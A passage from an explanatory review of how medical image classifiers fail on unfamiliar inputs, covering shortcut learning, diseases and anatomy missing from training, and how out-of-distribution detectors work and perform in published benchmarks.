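The association does not have to be perfect. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a training set built so that 75% of the pneumothorax images contain a drain and 75% of the others do not. The rule "drain means pneumothorax" is right for 75% of these images, so it helps during training. It would be right for only half of the test set, which has equal numbers of all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain.

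Many recent chest models build on CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with text. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined six of them, and according to Pedersen and colleagues, all six did better on images with drains than on those without. Pedersen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the internal features of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

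This is weak evidence of a shortcut, partly because the drain labels were unreliable. Software had labelled drains in the images without pneumothorax, and it missed a drain in three of the five that Pedersen and colleagues inspected. It also reported a drain in about 46% of the images without pneumothorax in the test set, which seems too high. The researchers advise caution and note that they tested only one model.

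Foundation models, which learn from large, varied collections before developers adapt them to a task, also pick up differences between sources. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) found that such a model's internal features for breast cancer slides clustered clearly by hospital. A classifier built on these features could therefore use the hospital as a clue, though the clusters don't show that it does.

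*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) comes closer to showing a practical effect. The researchers compared foundation models on 17 public collections of brain MRI scans. The models' features captured a property of the scans well within each collection, but a classifier trained to predict that property in one collection did not transfer reliably to others. The paper also cites a study of ten mammography collections, in which classifiers trained on the pooled images made different errors in different collections. Larger models have not removed the problem, though these studies do not show how often it leads to a wrong diagnosis in a hospital.

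### Familiar features in a new combination

An OOD detector may not flag the cases that a shortcut gets wrong. In the invented example, a healthy adult is out of distribution because neither source supplied one. But the training set contains 1,000 adult chests and 1,000 pairs of healthy lungs, so only the combination of features in the radiograph is new.

Suppose a detector represents each image with two numbers. The first is 1 for an adult and 0 for a child, and the second is 1 for diseased lungs and 0 for healthy ones. Because the training set contains only diseased adults and healthy children, every training image is (1, 1) or (0, 0), while a healthy adult is (1, 0). Each of the healthy adult's values occurs in half of the training images, so a detector that checks the numbers separately finds nothing unusual. A detector that also checks which values occur together could flag the image.

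But a detector that reads the task model's inner layers may never receive the second number. If age is enough to predict the label, training does little to make the model keep information about the lungs. In the extreme case, the model represents every adult by the same number, and no detector that uses only this number can separate healthy adults from diseased ones. The model's confidence would not reveal the problem either, because the model would predict disease for every adult with the same confidence.

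Images from a new hospital can be easier to flag than those of an untreated pneumothorax, because they may also differ in contrast or in the style of their markers. The training set contains many chests without drains and many collapsed lungs, including some collapsed lungs without drains. An image of an untreated pneumothorax is therefore in-distribution, although the model is more likely to miss the disease.

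### High scores and concentrated errors

Models that rely on shortcuts tend to score well on test images selected in the same way as their training images, then make errors concentrated in particular groups of patients or hospitals. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a study by Pedrosa and colleagues, whose COVID-19 models performed well on images from the collection they were trained on and significantly worse on other collections.

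The model's errors are mainly on patients for whom the shortcut leads to the wrong diagnosis, such as healthy adults in the invented example. A high average score can hide these errors.

Testing a model at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. A model that associates the bedside view with severe disease may score well at many hospitals partly because the association holds there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize both this view and the patient's sex on images from new hospitals.

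A more direct test uses images that have only the disease or only the suspected shortcut, such as untreated pneumothorax or healthy lungs with a drain. Roberts and colleagues also suggest testing COVID-19 models on radiographs from before the pandemic. None of those patients had the disease, so every positive result is an error. This test can reveal false positives even when the shortcut that caused them is unknown, but it cannot reveal missed cases.

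## Diseases and anatomy left out of training

Many diseases are missing from training sets altogether, so their chance of inclusion in the selection formula is zero. Some are left out because they are rare. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) required at least 100 cases of a skin condition before including it among those their model should name. A clinic that sees two cases a year would need 50 years to collect that many.

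Diseases are also left out because training collections use a fixed list of labels. CheXpert has labels for 14 observations, and Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *CheXseen* that some serious conditions, such as pneumomediastinum (air leaking into the space between the lungs), do not appear in any of the commonly used chest collections. Developers may also shorten the list. According to *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, the developers of a Vietnamese chest system had images marked with 22 types of lesion but trained their lesion detector on only the 17 most common.

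Developers also leave out some conditions deliberately, often because the correct label is doubtful. The organizers of a 2019 skin-image competition excluded borderline growths of pigment cells, which are hard to classify as either moles or melanomas. Even carefully chosen collections lack diseases that emerged later. For example, none completed before the end of 2019 contains COVID-19.

### No images, no label or too few examples

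Suppose a developer is building a model to recognize pneumonia and pleural effusion, and removes the radiographs of patients who have a pneumothorax. The model then trains on no images of collapsed lungs.

If the developer keeps radiographs of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in the training set but has no label for it, the result depends on how images are labelled "normal". If a radiologist has confirmed each normal image, a collapsed lung counts as "not normal", and the model can learn that it indicates disease. But if software labels an image normal whenever pneumonia and effusion are both absent, training rewards the model for calling a collapsed lung normal, which is probably worse than leaving those images out.

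A model may also fail to learn a label that has very few training examples. If 20 of 10,000 training images show a pneumothorax, a model that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct these misses.

Shi and colleagues compared the first two situations using CheXpert. They treated three common findings as "seen": pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and consolidation (lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air). Six others, including pneumothorax and fractures, were "unseen". One model trained on all images with all labels, another on all images but without the labels for the six unseen diseases, and a third only on images showing none of the six. All three kept an accurate "no disease" label, so images showing an unlabelled disease were not marked as disease-free.

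The table gives the AUROC for telling diseased radiographs from disease-free ones, depending on which diseases the patients had.

| Training set | Only unseen diseases | Only seen diseases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, all labels | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| All images, six labels removed | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Images of the six diseases removed | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.997 |

Removing the labels did no harm here, but for patients who had only unseen diseases, removing the images raised the share of diseased-healthy pairs that the model ranked wrongly from 4.3% to 6.3%.

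Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to report unseen diseases as "no disease", but their results support a weaker claim. An AUROC of 0.937 means that the model usually gave a diseased radiograph a more abnormal score than one without disease. They do not report how many patients a fixed threshold would have missed. The images of all six diseases came from the same collection as the training images, and a less familiar disease might be harder to recognize as abnormal.

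When patients had both seen and unseen diseases, the models nearly always detected that something was wrong, and they detected the seen diseases about as well as the model trained with all the labels. But they have no output for the unseen diseases. If pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is unseen, for example, the model can report the effusion in a patient who has both conditions, but not the pneumothorax.

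### One unseen disease in two kinds of model

A model's design affects which error an unseen disease causes. For example, a classifier with three labels, "pneumonia", "effusion" and "normal", might be given a radiograph of a pneumothorax. Because the image matches none of the labels well, the raw scores might all be low, at −3 for pneumonia, −2 for effusion and −4 for normal.

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%, so the model reports an effusion even though all three scores are low. If the score for "normal" had been −1 instead of −4, the model would have reported a normal chest, also with a probability of 67%.

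If the hospital instead uses separate detectors for pneumonia and effusion, and they produce the same raw scores of −3 and −2, the sigmoid function converts these to about 5% and 12%. Both are below a 50% threshold, so neither detector reports a disease and the patient appears to have nothing wrong.

A classifier that must choose one label therefore assigns the unseen disease to whichever label it resembles most. The patient may get a wrong diagnosis or, if "normal" is one of the labels, false reassurance. If every label is a type of lesion, the diagnosis is always wrong. Single-disease detectors are more likely to miss the unseen disease. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, give the example of interstitial lung disease, which may not trigger a pneumonia detector. A detector can also raise a false alarm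 if the unseen disease looks like its target.

In all these cases the image is correct and looks ordinary, and the model's wrong answer is plausible. Anyone who opens a misfiled knee radiograph can see the mistake, but a doctor can notice this kind of error only by recognizing the disease that was left out of training. These images are also harder for OOD detectors to flag than unrelated images, because the disease may change only a small part of a familiar picture.

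### The long tail of skin conditions

Rare diseases can together make up a large share of a clinic's patients. If 100 conditions each affect one patient in 500, they account for 20% of patients. Researchers call these conditions the long tail because, on a chart of conditions ordered by frequency, they form a long row of short bars after a few tall ones.

Dermatology has a particularly long tail of rare conditions. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier Google study in which 26 common skin conditions made up about 80% of the cases sent to dermatologists for remote diagnosis, and hundreds of rarer conditions made up the rest. A model with only those 26 labels would have no correct answer for about one case in five.

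Roy and colleagues used 14,427 cases from the same source, collected at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They classed 199 conditions as rare because each had fewer than 100 cases, and some had only one. The rare conditions had 3,130 cases in total, an average of about 16 each (Roy and Ren, 2022, *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*).

Developers can give rare conditions more weight during training, or use methods designed to learn from a few examples. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that neither approach improves accuracy on rare skin conditions by much. Both also need at least one example, so they cannot help with a condition that first appears after training.

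Roy and colleagues therefore tried to flag rare conditions as unfamiliar instead of naming them. They divided the 199 conditions into separate groups for training, validation and testing, so that every rare condition in the test was new to the model. They note that this may be harder than real use, where some rare cases would involve conditions from the training set.

### The unknown class in a skin-image competition

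The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) tested this problem in its 2019 competition for skin-image classifiers. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants received 25,331 training images of eight kinds of lesion, including moles, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The 8,238 test images also included other conditions, mostly scars and benign inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis. Entrants knew about this ninth class and had to label its images as unknown. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the class contained 2,047 images, about a quarter of the test set.

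The 25 best algorithms recognized 11% of the unknown images on average, no better than random guessing among nine classes. The winning algorithm recognized 1.6%, although its developers had collected extra images of healthy skin, warts and cysts to prepare for the unknown class.

On average, the 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the unknown images as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues warn that many patients would have unnecessary biopsies if doctors followed such results.

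The algorithms mistook the images for classes that looked similar, as in the pneumothorax example. They labelled 44% of scars and 36% of inflammatory lesions as basal cell carcinoma, probably because all three tend to be pink. They labelled 31% of normal variations, such as patches of darker skin, as melanoma.

The scoring may have contributed to the poor results. The organizers ranked algorithms by balanced accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the nine classes. The unknown class therefore counted for only a ninth of the score, although it made up a quarter of the images. An algorithm that labeled more images unknown risked losing points in the other eight classes.

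Dermatologists also found the task hard. In a separate comparison using 1,269 of the test images, 18 dermatologists recognized 26% of the unknown images, compared with 6% for the algorithms. The algorithms did better than the dermatologists in most of the other classes, so a comparison limited to those classes would have made the algorithms look safer than they were.

Some researchers still make such comparisons. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a newer classifier whose developers removed the unknown images and tested it on the remaining 6,191. This is a fair test of how well the classifier separates the eight classes, but it does not measure how the classifier handles a condition outside them, such as eczema.

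Algorithms in the competition also did much worse on classes with no training images than on classes with few. Dermatofibromas (small benign lumps) and vascular lesions each had fewer than 300 training images, while moles made up more than half of the training set. The median algorithm recognized 42% of the dermatofibromas, 44% of the vascular lesions and 84% of the moles, but only 1% of the unknown images. The number of examples was not the only factor, because the median algorithm recognized only 30% of actinic keratoses and 34% of squamous cell carcinomas, although both classes had more training images than dermatofibromas or vascular lesions.

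A disease in the training set can also look unusual in a particular patient. The 25 best algorithms recognized 71% of melanomas with brown pigment but only 46% of those without it. They labelled 27% of the unpigmented ones as basal cell carcinoma.

### Rare cancers in a skin app

Lloyd Steele and colleagues tested whether an app sold directly to the public could detect this kind of melanoma and Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. The app was a certified medical device in Europe, according to Medical Xpress' *Skin cancer app fails to identify rare, aggressive cancers* (2021). It was advertised as able to diagnose 95% of skin cancers.

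esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* gives the results for 116 images. The app rated 5 of 28 Merkel cell carcinomas and 8 of 35 unpigmented melanomas as low-risk, so it caught 79.4% of the cancers. But it also rated about 62% of the benign lesions as high-risk, which makes the 79.4% much less impressive. An app that rated lesions at random, with 62% as high-risk, would catch about 62% of the cancers.

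A second model, available only for research, listed possible diagnoses for each image. Merkel cell carcinoma was not among its top five diagnoses for any of the 28 images of that cancer, which suggests that the model's training set may not have included the disease. The app, by contrast, could still give a correct result for such a patient, because it could output "high-risk" without identifying the cancer.

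### Asking only whether a radiograph is abnormal

Nabulsi and colleagues at Google applied the same idea to chest radiographs. They argued that nobody can build a separate detector for every possible disease, and trained a model to detect whether a radiograph shows anything a doctor needs to act on. Training such a model does not require a label for every disease.

The training set contained 250,066 radiographs from hospitals in five Indian cities. The researchers removed every known case of tuberculosis, and the images dated from before 2019, so none showed COVID-19. They then tested the model on both diseases.

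The model detected tuberculosis well in two public collections, one from China and one from the United States, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97. At a strict threshold, it detected 81% of the tuberculosis cases in one collection and 91% in the other, while flagging about 5% and 6% of the other radiographs. Radiologists who saw the same images without patient information detected 70% and 79% of the cases, and flagged about 5% and 4% of the other radiographs.

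The result for COVID-19 was much weaker. At two hospitals in Illinois, the AUROCs for separating patients with a positive COVID-19 test from those with a negative one were 0.68 and 0.65. Nabulsi and colleagues give two reasons. Many infected patients have a normal chest radiograph, a limitation no image model can correct, and 24.9% of the uninfected patients at one hospital and 31.5% at the other had some other abnormality that the model should flag. The model's AUROC for its intended task, separating abnormal from normal radiographs, was 0.86 at both hospitals.

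The model was therefore better at recognizing abnormal radiographs than the COVID-19 scores suggest, but a negative result was still of little use for ruling out the disease. At the second hospital, with a threshold meant to catch nearly every case, the model classified only 59 of 605 patients as negative. About 44% of those 59 had COVID-19, compared with 47.9% of all patients there.

The success with tuberculosis is also limited evidence about unseen diseases. The researchers found the tuberculosis cases by searching the written reports, so cases the reports did not mention may have stayed in the training set. More importantly, tuberculosis often causes consolidation or effusion, which other diseases in the training set also cause. Nabulsi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested unseen diseases, not unseen features. A disease with an unfamiliar appearance could be harder to detect.

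The thresholds also depended on having images of the new disease. The researchers chose them using 200 radiographs from one of the tuberculosis collections and 200 from one of the COVID-19 hospitals. Early in an outbreak, a hospital may not have enough confirmed cases to set thresholds this way.

Even when the model is right, its output does not identify the disease. A patient with tuberculosis may need isolation and a sputum test, while one with heart failure needs different treatment, but both get a high abnormality score. The score is enough to decide whose radiograph a radiologist should read first. In a simulated reading queue, sorting by the score shortened the wait for abnormal radiographs by 7–28%. The simulation assumed that every radiograph takes the same time to read and ignored differences in urgency between diseases.

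### Missed fractures at Phu Tho

A model that only separates normal from abnormal radiographs can still miss a disease that is rare in its training set. One system with this design had an F1 score that fell from 0.831 to 0.653 in hospital use. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* compares the system's results with radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam in November and December 2020. None of the training images came from that hospital.

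The system flagged 68.6% of the 1,756 abnormal examinations, so it missed about 550. Many of those it missed showed rib or collarbone fractures. Only 0.46% of the training examples showed such a fracture. On images with the same mix of findings, a model that missed every one would lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy, so it could easily score well in the laboratory despite this weakness.

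The small number of examples is a plausible explanation, but in laboratory tests a second network in the same system found fractures better than it found most other lesions. This network marks the location of each lesion after the classifier flags a radiograph. Its average precision, which rises when it finds more lesions with fewer false detections, was 0.459 for collarbone fractures and 0.381 for rib fractures, compared with an average of 0.365 across all 17 lesion types.

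The second network had an advantage because it trained on boxes that radiologists had drawn around each lesion, whereas the classifier received only one label for the whole image. A thin break in a rib takes up a small part of a chest radiograph, and a box marks its location. But the second network receives only images that the classifier has called abnormal, so it cannot detect a fracture in an image that the classifier called normal.

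The lower share of abnormal images at the hospital and the radiologists' extra clinical information may also have contributed to the drop in F1. For instance, a radiologist who knows that a patient has fallen may look more carefully at the ribs. The researchers add that the mix of diseases may have differed, and that the training images came from both computed and digital radiography equipment, while the hospital used only digital radiography.

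They had no breakdown of the diseases at the hospital, so they could not calculate how much of the fall was due to fractures. Some of the apparent misses may not have been errors, because software counted a report as normal only if it contained a standard phrase for each of four regions: the chest wall, the lining of the lungs, the lungs themselves and the area between them. If a radiologist described a healthy chest in other words, the software would have counted the report as abnormal.

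Developers also disagree about whether old fractures count as "abnormal". Nabulsi and colleagues labelled healed fractures as normal, since they need no treatment. Under the rule at Phu Tho, a report that described a healed fracture instead of using the standard phrase for the chest wall would count as abnormal. A model that classified an X-ray with a healed fracture as normal could therefore be correct in the first study but have missed an abnormality in the second.

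### Rare anatomy and vision-language models

Training sets can also contain few or no examples of some healthy anatomy. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at the bottom), and between one in 800 and one in 2,700 babies has extra fingers or toes. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski et al., 2025) tested how well vision-language models recognize such variants.

Unlike the classifiers above, these models have no fixed list of labels, so they can output "six fingers". They are also trained on huge collections of text and images, which probably include some rare anatomy, so the problem is more likely to be too few examples than none.

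Mayer and colleagues paired 100 images of unusual anatomy with 100 of typical anatomy and asked the same question about both images in each pair, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side the tip of the heart is on. The images included CT and MRI scans, radiographs, ultrasound images and photographs. The questions needed little medical knowledge, so a wrong answer was more likely to reflect a failure to interpret the image.

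The average accuracy of 25 models was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. GPT-5 did best on the unusual images, scoring 44%, compared with 80% on the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on typical anatomy, at 90%, but scored 25% on the unusual images. Three medical students with little experience of radiology averaged 91% on typical anatomy and 83% on unusual anatomy, which shows that most of the unusual features were visible.

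Depending on the model, between 41% and 95% of the wrong answers on unusual images described typical anatomy. The models answered "two" in 96% of cases where patients had a single fused kidney, and "five" in 74% of cases where patients had extra fingers. Even without a fixed list of labels, the models tended to give the familiar answer.

Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **A larger model.** The smallest and largest versions of Qwen3-VL scored 25.0% and 25.9% on unusual anatomy, although the largest has more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
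- **A warning.** Telling the models that the image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points for the other.
- **More reasoning.** Giving three models more computation before they answered changed their accuracy on unusual images by only 1 to 4 points.
- **An "Unsure" option.** The leading models chose it for 2.5% of the unusual images and 3.1% of the typical ones, so their doubts did not track the unusual anatomy.

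A misleading hint could also cause the opposite error. When the researchers wrongly suggested that the anatomy was unusual, the models did worse on typical images. This suggests that the models relied heavily on expectations set by training or by the question. The researchers could not establish how much of the problem came from the part of a model that processes the image and how much from the part that writes the answer.

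The percentages for individual variants are rough, because the 100 unusual images were spread over 34 questions. Only four of them tested the position of the heart, for example. All the images came from public sources, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make the scores too high. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models in the test date from 2025, and later versions may do better.

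When asked directly whether anything was unusual, the models called most of the images unusual, including most of the typical ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the actual variant in only 34.1% of the unusual images it flagged.

Mayer and colleagues also asked three models a few questions about treatment. Here the pattern reversed, and the models did better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy. Their written reasoning suggested that they had not recognized the variants. They tended to choose the more cautious treatment, which was right for the patients with unusual anatomy but wrong for the others. In several cases, they justified that choice with invented findings.

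## How detectors work, and which kinds of input they catch

A classifier with fixed labels has no "Unsure" option, but developers can add an OOD detector to it. Most detectors use one of four signals: the task model's output probabilities, the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images, the output of a classifier trained on examples of outliers, or the error a network makes when reproducing the image.

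### Maximum class probability

The simplest detector relies on the task model's confidence. If the softmax probabilities for K labels are p₁(x) to p_K(x), the score is

s(x) = 1 − max p_k(x)

One detection method scores an image by subtracting the probability of the model's predicted class from 1. An image classified as pneumonia with 95% probability scores 0.05, and one classified with 55% probability scores 0.45. The method needs no extra training and no access to the model's inner layers, but it works only if the model is less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

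Softmax also discards information that could help, since it gives raw scores of 2 and −1 the same 95% as 12 and 9. A variant called the energy score keeps the difference. In its basic form, it is

E(x) = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

where z₁ to z_K are the raw scores. The energy is −2.05 for the first pair and −12.05 for the second, and a higher value means a less familiar image. In the earlier example of a pneumothorax with raw scores of −3, −2 and −4, softmax gave a probability of 67%, but the energy is +1.59, which could be high enough to flag the image.

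Another variant, ODIN, first changes the pixels slightly to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. It also divides the raw scores by a constant (the "temperature") before applying softmax. When a model has only two labels, changing the temperature alone does not change how images rank, because the maximum probability depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. In the brain-scan tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the maximum probability had exactly the same AUROC with and without temperature scaling on every data set.

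### Distance in feature space

Just before its last layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features. A detector can measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. A straight-line distance can mislead, because some features vary much more than others among ordinary images. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

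Here v is the new image's list of features and μ is the average list for one class. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The detector calculates the distance to each class and uses the smallest. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the square root, which does not change the ranking of images.

Suppose two features vary independently around the origin, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula then becomes √(v₁²/4 + v₂²/0.25). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the origin in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4. If both features follow a bell curve, about 61% of ordinary images have a Mahalanobis distance above 1, and only about one in 3,000 has a distance above 4. A threshold of 2.45 would catch the second point and wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images.

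Now suppose an image of a disease absent from the training set lies at (0.5, 0.1). Its distance from the centre is √(0.25/4 + 0.01/0.25), or about 0.3, so the detector accepts it, even though the disease may be serious. By these two features, the image is more typical than about 95% of ordinary images, so any threshold low enough to catch it would reject nearly all of them.

A method called Residual measures an image's features only in the directions where the training images vary least. In the example, it would ignore the first feature, so (2, 0) would score 0 and (0, 2) would score 2. ViM combines the Residual score with the energy score.

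Nearest-neighbour methods score an image by its distance in feature space to nearby training images, for example to the eighth closest. This helps when the training images form separate clusters, because the method doesn't rely on their average. If standing chest radiographs have a feature value near −5 and bedside ones near +5, their average is 0. An odd image at 0 would have a Mahalanobis distance of 0 from that average, even though every training image is about 5 units away.

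Nearest-neighbour detectors need the training images or their features at the hospital, but privacy rules or the developer's commercial interests may prevent sharing them. *DIsoN* describes a method that avoids sharing either. For each new image, the hospital and the developer jointly train a network to distinguish it from the training images, exchanging only the network's weights. An unfamiliar image should be easy to distinguish, so the fewer training rounds this takes, the more likely the image is to be OOD. The method takes between about 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image.

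### Classifiers trained on examples of outliers

If developers can collect examples of unfamiliar images, they can train a classifier to recognize them. One version takes the task model's features and calculates

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

where w·v is a weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the score is close to 1 for the outliers and close to 0 for ordinary images. The voting method that rejected limb radiographs and the gates for fundus photographs also learned from outliers, and both were nearly perfect on the kinds of image they had trained on.

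This approach can miss new kinds of outlier because the classifier learns only how the known outliers differ from ordinary images. In the two-feature example, suppose all the known outliers lie near (0, 2). With weights of 0 and 3 and a constant of −3, the classifier gives (0, 2) a score of 0.95 and the origin a score of 0.05. A new kind of outlier at (8, 0) also scores 0.05, because the first feature has a weight of 0. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4, so a distance detector would flag it.

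Developers can also generate artificial outliers, with mixed results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) compares three such methods, using classes left out of training in four medical data sets. Their average AUROCs were 0.527, 0.598 and 0.798.

### Reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. If it has trained only on ordinary images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The usual score is the mean squared error,

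s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is a pixel in the original and x̂ᵢ is the same pixel in the rebuilt image. The GAN that detected lateral chest radiographs works on a similar principle.

An autoencoder's score is the squared error averaged over the whole image, so it can miss a small lesion. If the typical error is 0.1 per pixel, the score is 0.01. If a disease covers 1% of the image and the error there is 0.3, the score rises only to 0.0108. A healthy image that is slightly grainier than usual, with an error of 0.12 everywhere, scores 0.0144, so the detector rates it as more unusual than the diseased one.

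Diffusion models can also rebuild images. The detector adds random noise to the image, and a network trained on familiar images removes it step by step. Ideally, the network replaces anything unfamiliar with normal anatomy, and the difference from the original reveals the disease. Abdi and colleagues point out that this process is slow and sensitive to the amount of noise, and that the network may reproduce a disease faithfully. If the detector adds too little noise, the disease stays visible and the network can restore it, but too much noise also hides the normal anatomy, so even healthy images come out different from the originals.

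Their own method adds noise to an image in five steps, without rebuilding it. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image. The score combines the sum of these estimates with the sum of the changes between them, and the method flags an image if its score is unusual compared with those of familiar images. This takes 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a diffusion model that rebuilds the image.

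A related approach estimates the probability of an image directly, but it can assign higher probabilities to images unlike the training data than to images like it. Abdi and colleagues tested one such model, GLOW, on a collection of COVID-19 chest images. When the comparison images came from unrelated medical data sets, the AUROC was 0.09, so GLOW gave the unrelated image a higher probability than the chest image in about 91% of pairs.

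### Cao's benchmark

Cao and colleagues compared detectors from all four families on each of their three categories of OOD input. They ran four evaluations, each with a different task model, for frontal chest radiographs, lateral chest radiographs, fundus photographs and microscope images of lymph node tissue. The chest models learned 10 findings, and the researchers used images of four others (an enlarged heart, nodules, masses and pneumothorax) as examples of unseen diseases. For the fundus model, the examples came from a glaucoma research collection. The researchers had no suitable images of unseen diseases for the lymph node model.

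The unrelated images included handwritten digits, printed letters, clothes, small everyday photographs and random noise. The chest models also received bone radiographs, and the lymph node model received images of blood cells. Incorrectly acquired images included other views of the chest and poor fundus photographs.

Most of the detectors needed some outliers for tuning, if only to set a threshold. For unrelated images, Cao and colleagues picked three collections at random for tuning and tested the detectors on the rest. For the other two categories, they tuned on each collection in turn and tested on the others. For example, a detector might be tuned on images of pneumothorax and then tested on images of masses, nodules and enlarged hearts. This resembles clinical use, where developers do not know which unseen disease will appear.

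The fundus tests were probably easier because there was only one collection of poor photographs and one for the unseen disease, so the tuning and test images must have come from the same source. However, the paper's main text describes splitting every outlier collection in half, whereas the appendix describes keeping whole collections apart where possible.

Each test used equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The researchers repeated each evaluation 10 times with different selections of images.

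Many methods handled unrelated and incorrectly acquired images adequately in the two chest evaluations and the fundus evaluation. Cao and colleagues do not make this claim about histology, where the "incorrectly prepared" images were slides of other organs. Every method had difficulty with unseen diseases, and none was significantly more accurate than guessing on either frontal or lateral chest radiographs.

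The classifier trained on outliers had the highest average accuracy across all the tests, and Cao and colleagues recommend it as the default. That is reasonable for filtering out misfiled and badly taken images, but the average hides the failure on unseen diseases.

A simple method did surprisingly well. It compared the pixels of each new image with those of only 1,000 training images and used the eight nearest neighbours. This suggests that many of the outliers differed from the training images in obvious ways, such as their overall pattern of light and dark, which a detector can measure without medical knowledge.

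### Why unseen diseases score near chance

A detector can separate two groups of images only if the difference between the groups is large compared with the variation within them. Suppose a detector's scores for ordinary chest radiographs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If lateral views score 3 points higher on average, with the same spread, the AUROC is about 0.98. If a disease absent from the training set raises the score by only 0.2 points, the AUROC is about 0.56. Patients differ in build, posture and age, and these differences can easily affect the score more than a small nodule does.

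Cao's detectors also missed enlarged hearts, which affect a large part of a chest radiograph, so size does not fully explain which abnormalities detectors miss. An obvious feature can also be missing from the numbers that a detector uses. *DIsoN* reports a test in which a model trained to recognize enlarged hearts received radiographs showing pacemakers, which its training set had excluded. Pacemakers are bright metal objects that are easy to see, but the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.555 and the maximum probability 0.634, probably because a network can recognize an enlarged heart without representing pacemakers. The isolation method, which trains a network to find what is different about the new image, reached 0.839.

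A disease can also produce features that the network represents but associates with another label. If a pneumothorax produces features similar enough to those of a pleural effusion, they will lie near the average for effusion and the model will predict effusion with high confidence. Neither a distance detector nor a confidence detector would then flag the image.

The AUROC of 0.937 that Shi and colleagues found for unseen diseases is compatible with these results because their comparison group was healthy chests, so any sign of illness helped distinguish the two groups. Cao's in-distribution images included patients with 10 known findings, and a detector had to accept those patients while flagging the ones with an unseen disease. A score that rises with every abnormality cannot separate these two groups.

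The test itself may have caused some of the difficulty. Cao and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels for the autoencoders. If a radiograph covers 40 cm, each pixel then covers about 6 mm, which is coarse enough to erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. But this does not explain why the methods based on the task model failed, because they did not use the autoencoders. The frontal images also had software-generated labels, so some images treated as in-distribution may have shown an unseen disease.

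### OpenMIBOOD

Gutbrod and colleagues tested newer methods on harder images. *OpenMIBOOD* contains 14 data sets for three task models. One classifies cells in tissue slides as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third is the Alzheimer's model for brain MRI scans. The researchers compared 24 detection methods, none of which requires retraining the task model.

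They ranked the methods by their average AUROC on near-OOD images. The table gives results for seven of them. MDS is the standard Mahalanobis method, which uses the features just before the last layer, while MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers.

| Method | Tissue cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
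| Residual | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| MDS | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Maximum probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

On medical images, methods based on features did much better than those based only on the task model's outputs. The opposite tends to be true for everyday photographs, so a detector chosen for its results on photographs may work poorly on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues leave the exact reason open, but suggest that the difference arises because medical images vary less and medical models usually have fewer labels, which may keep the features of in-distribution images closer together.

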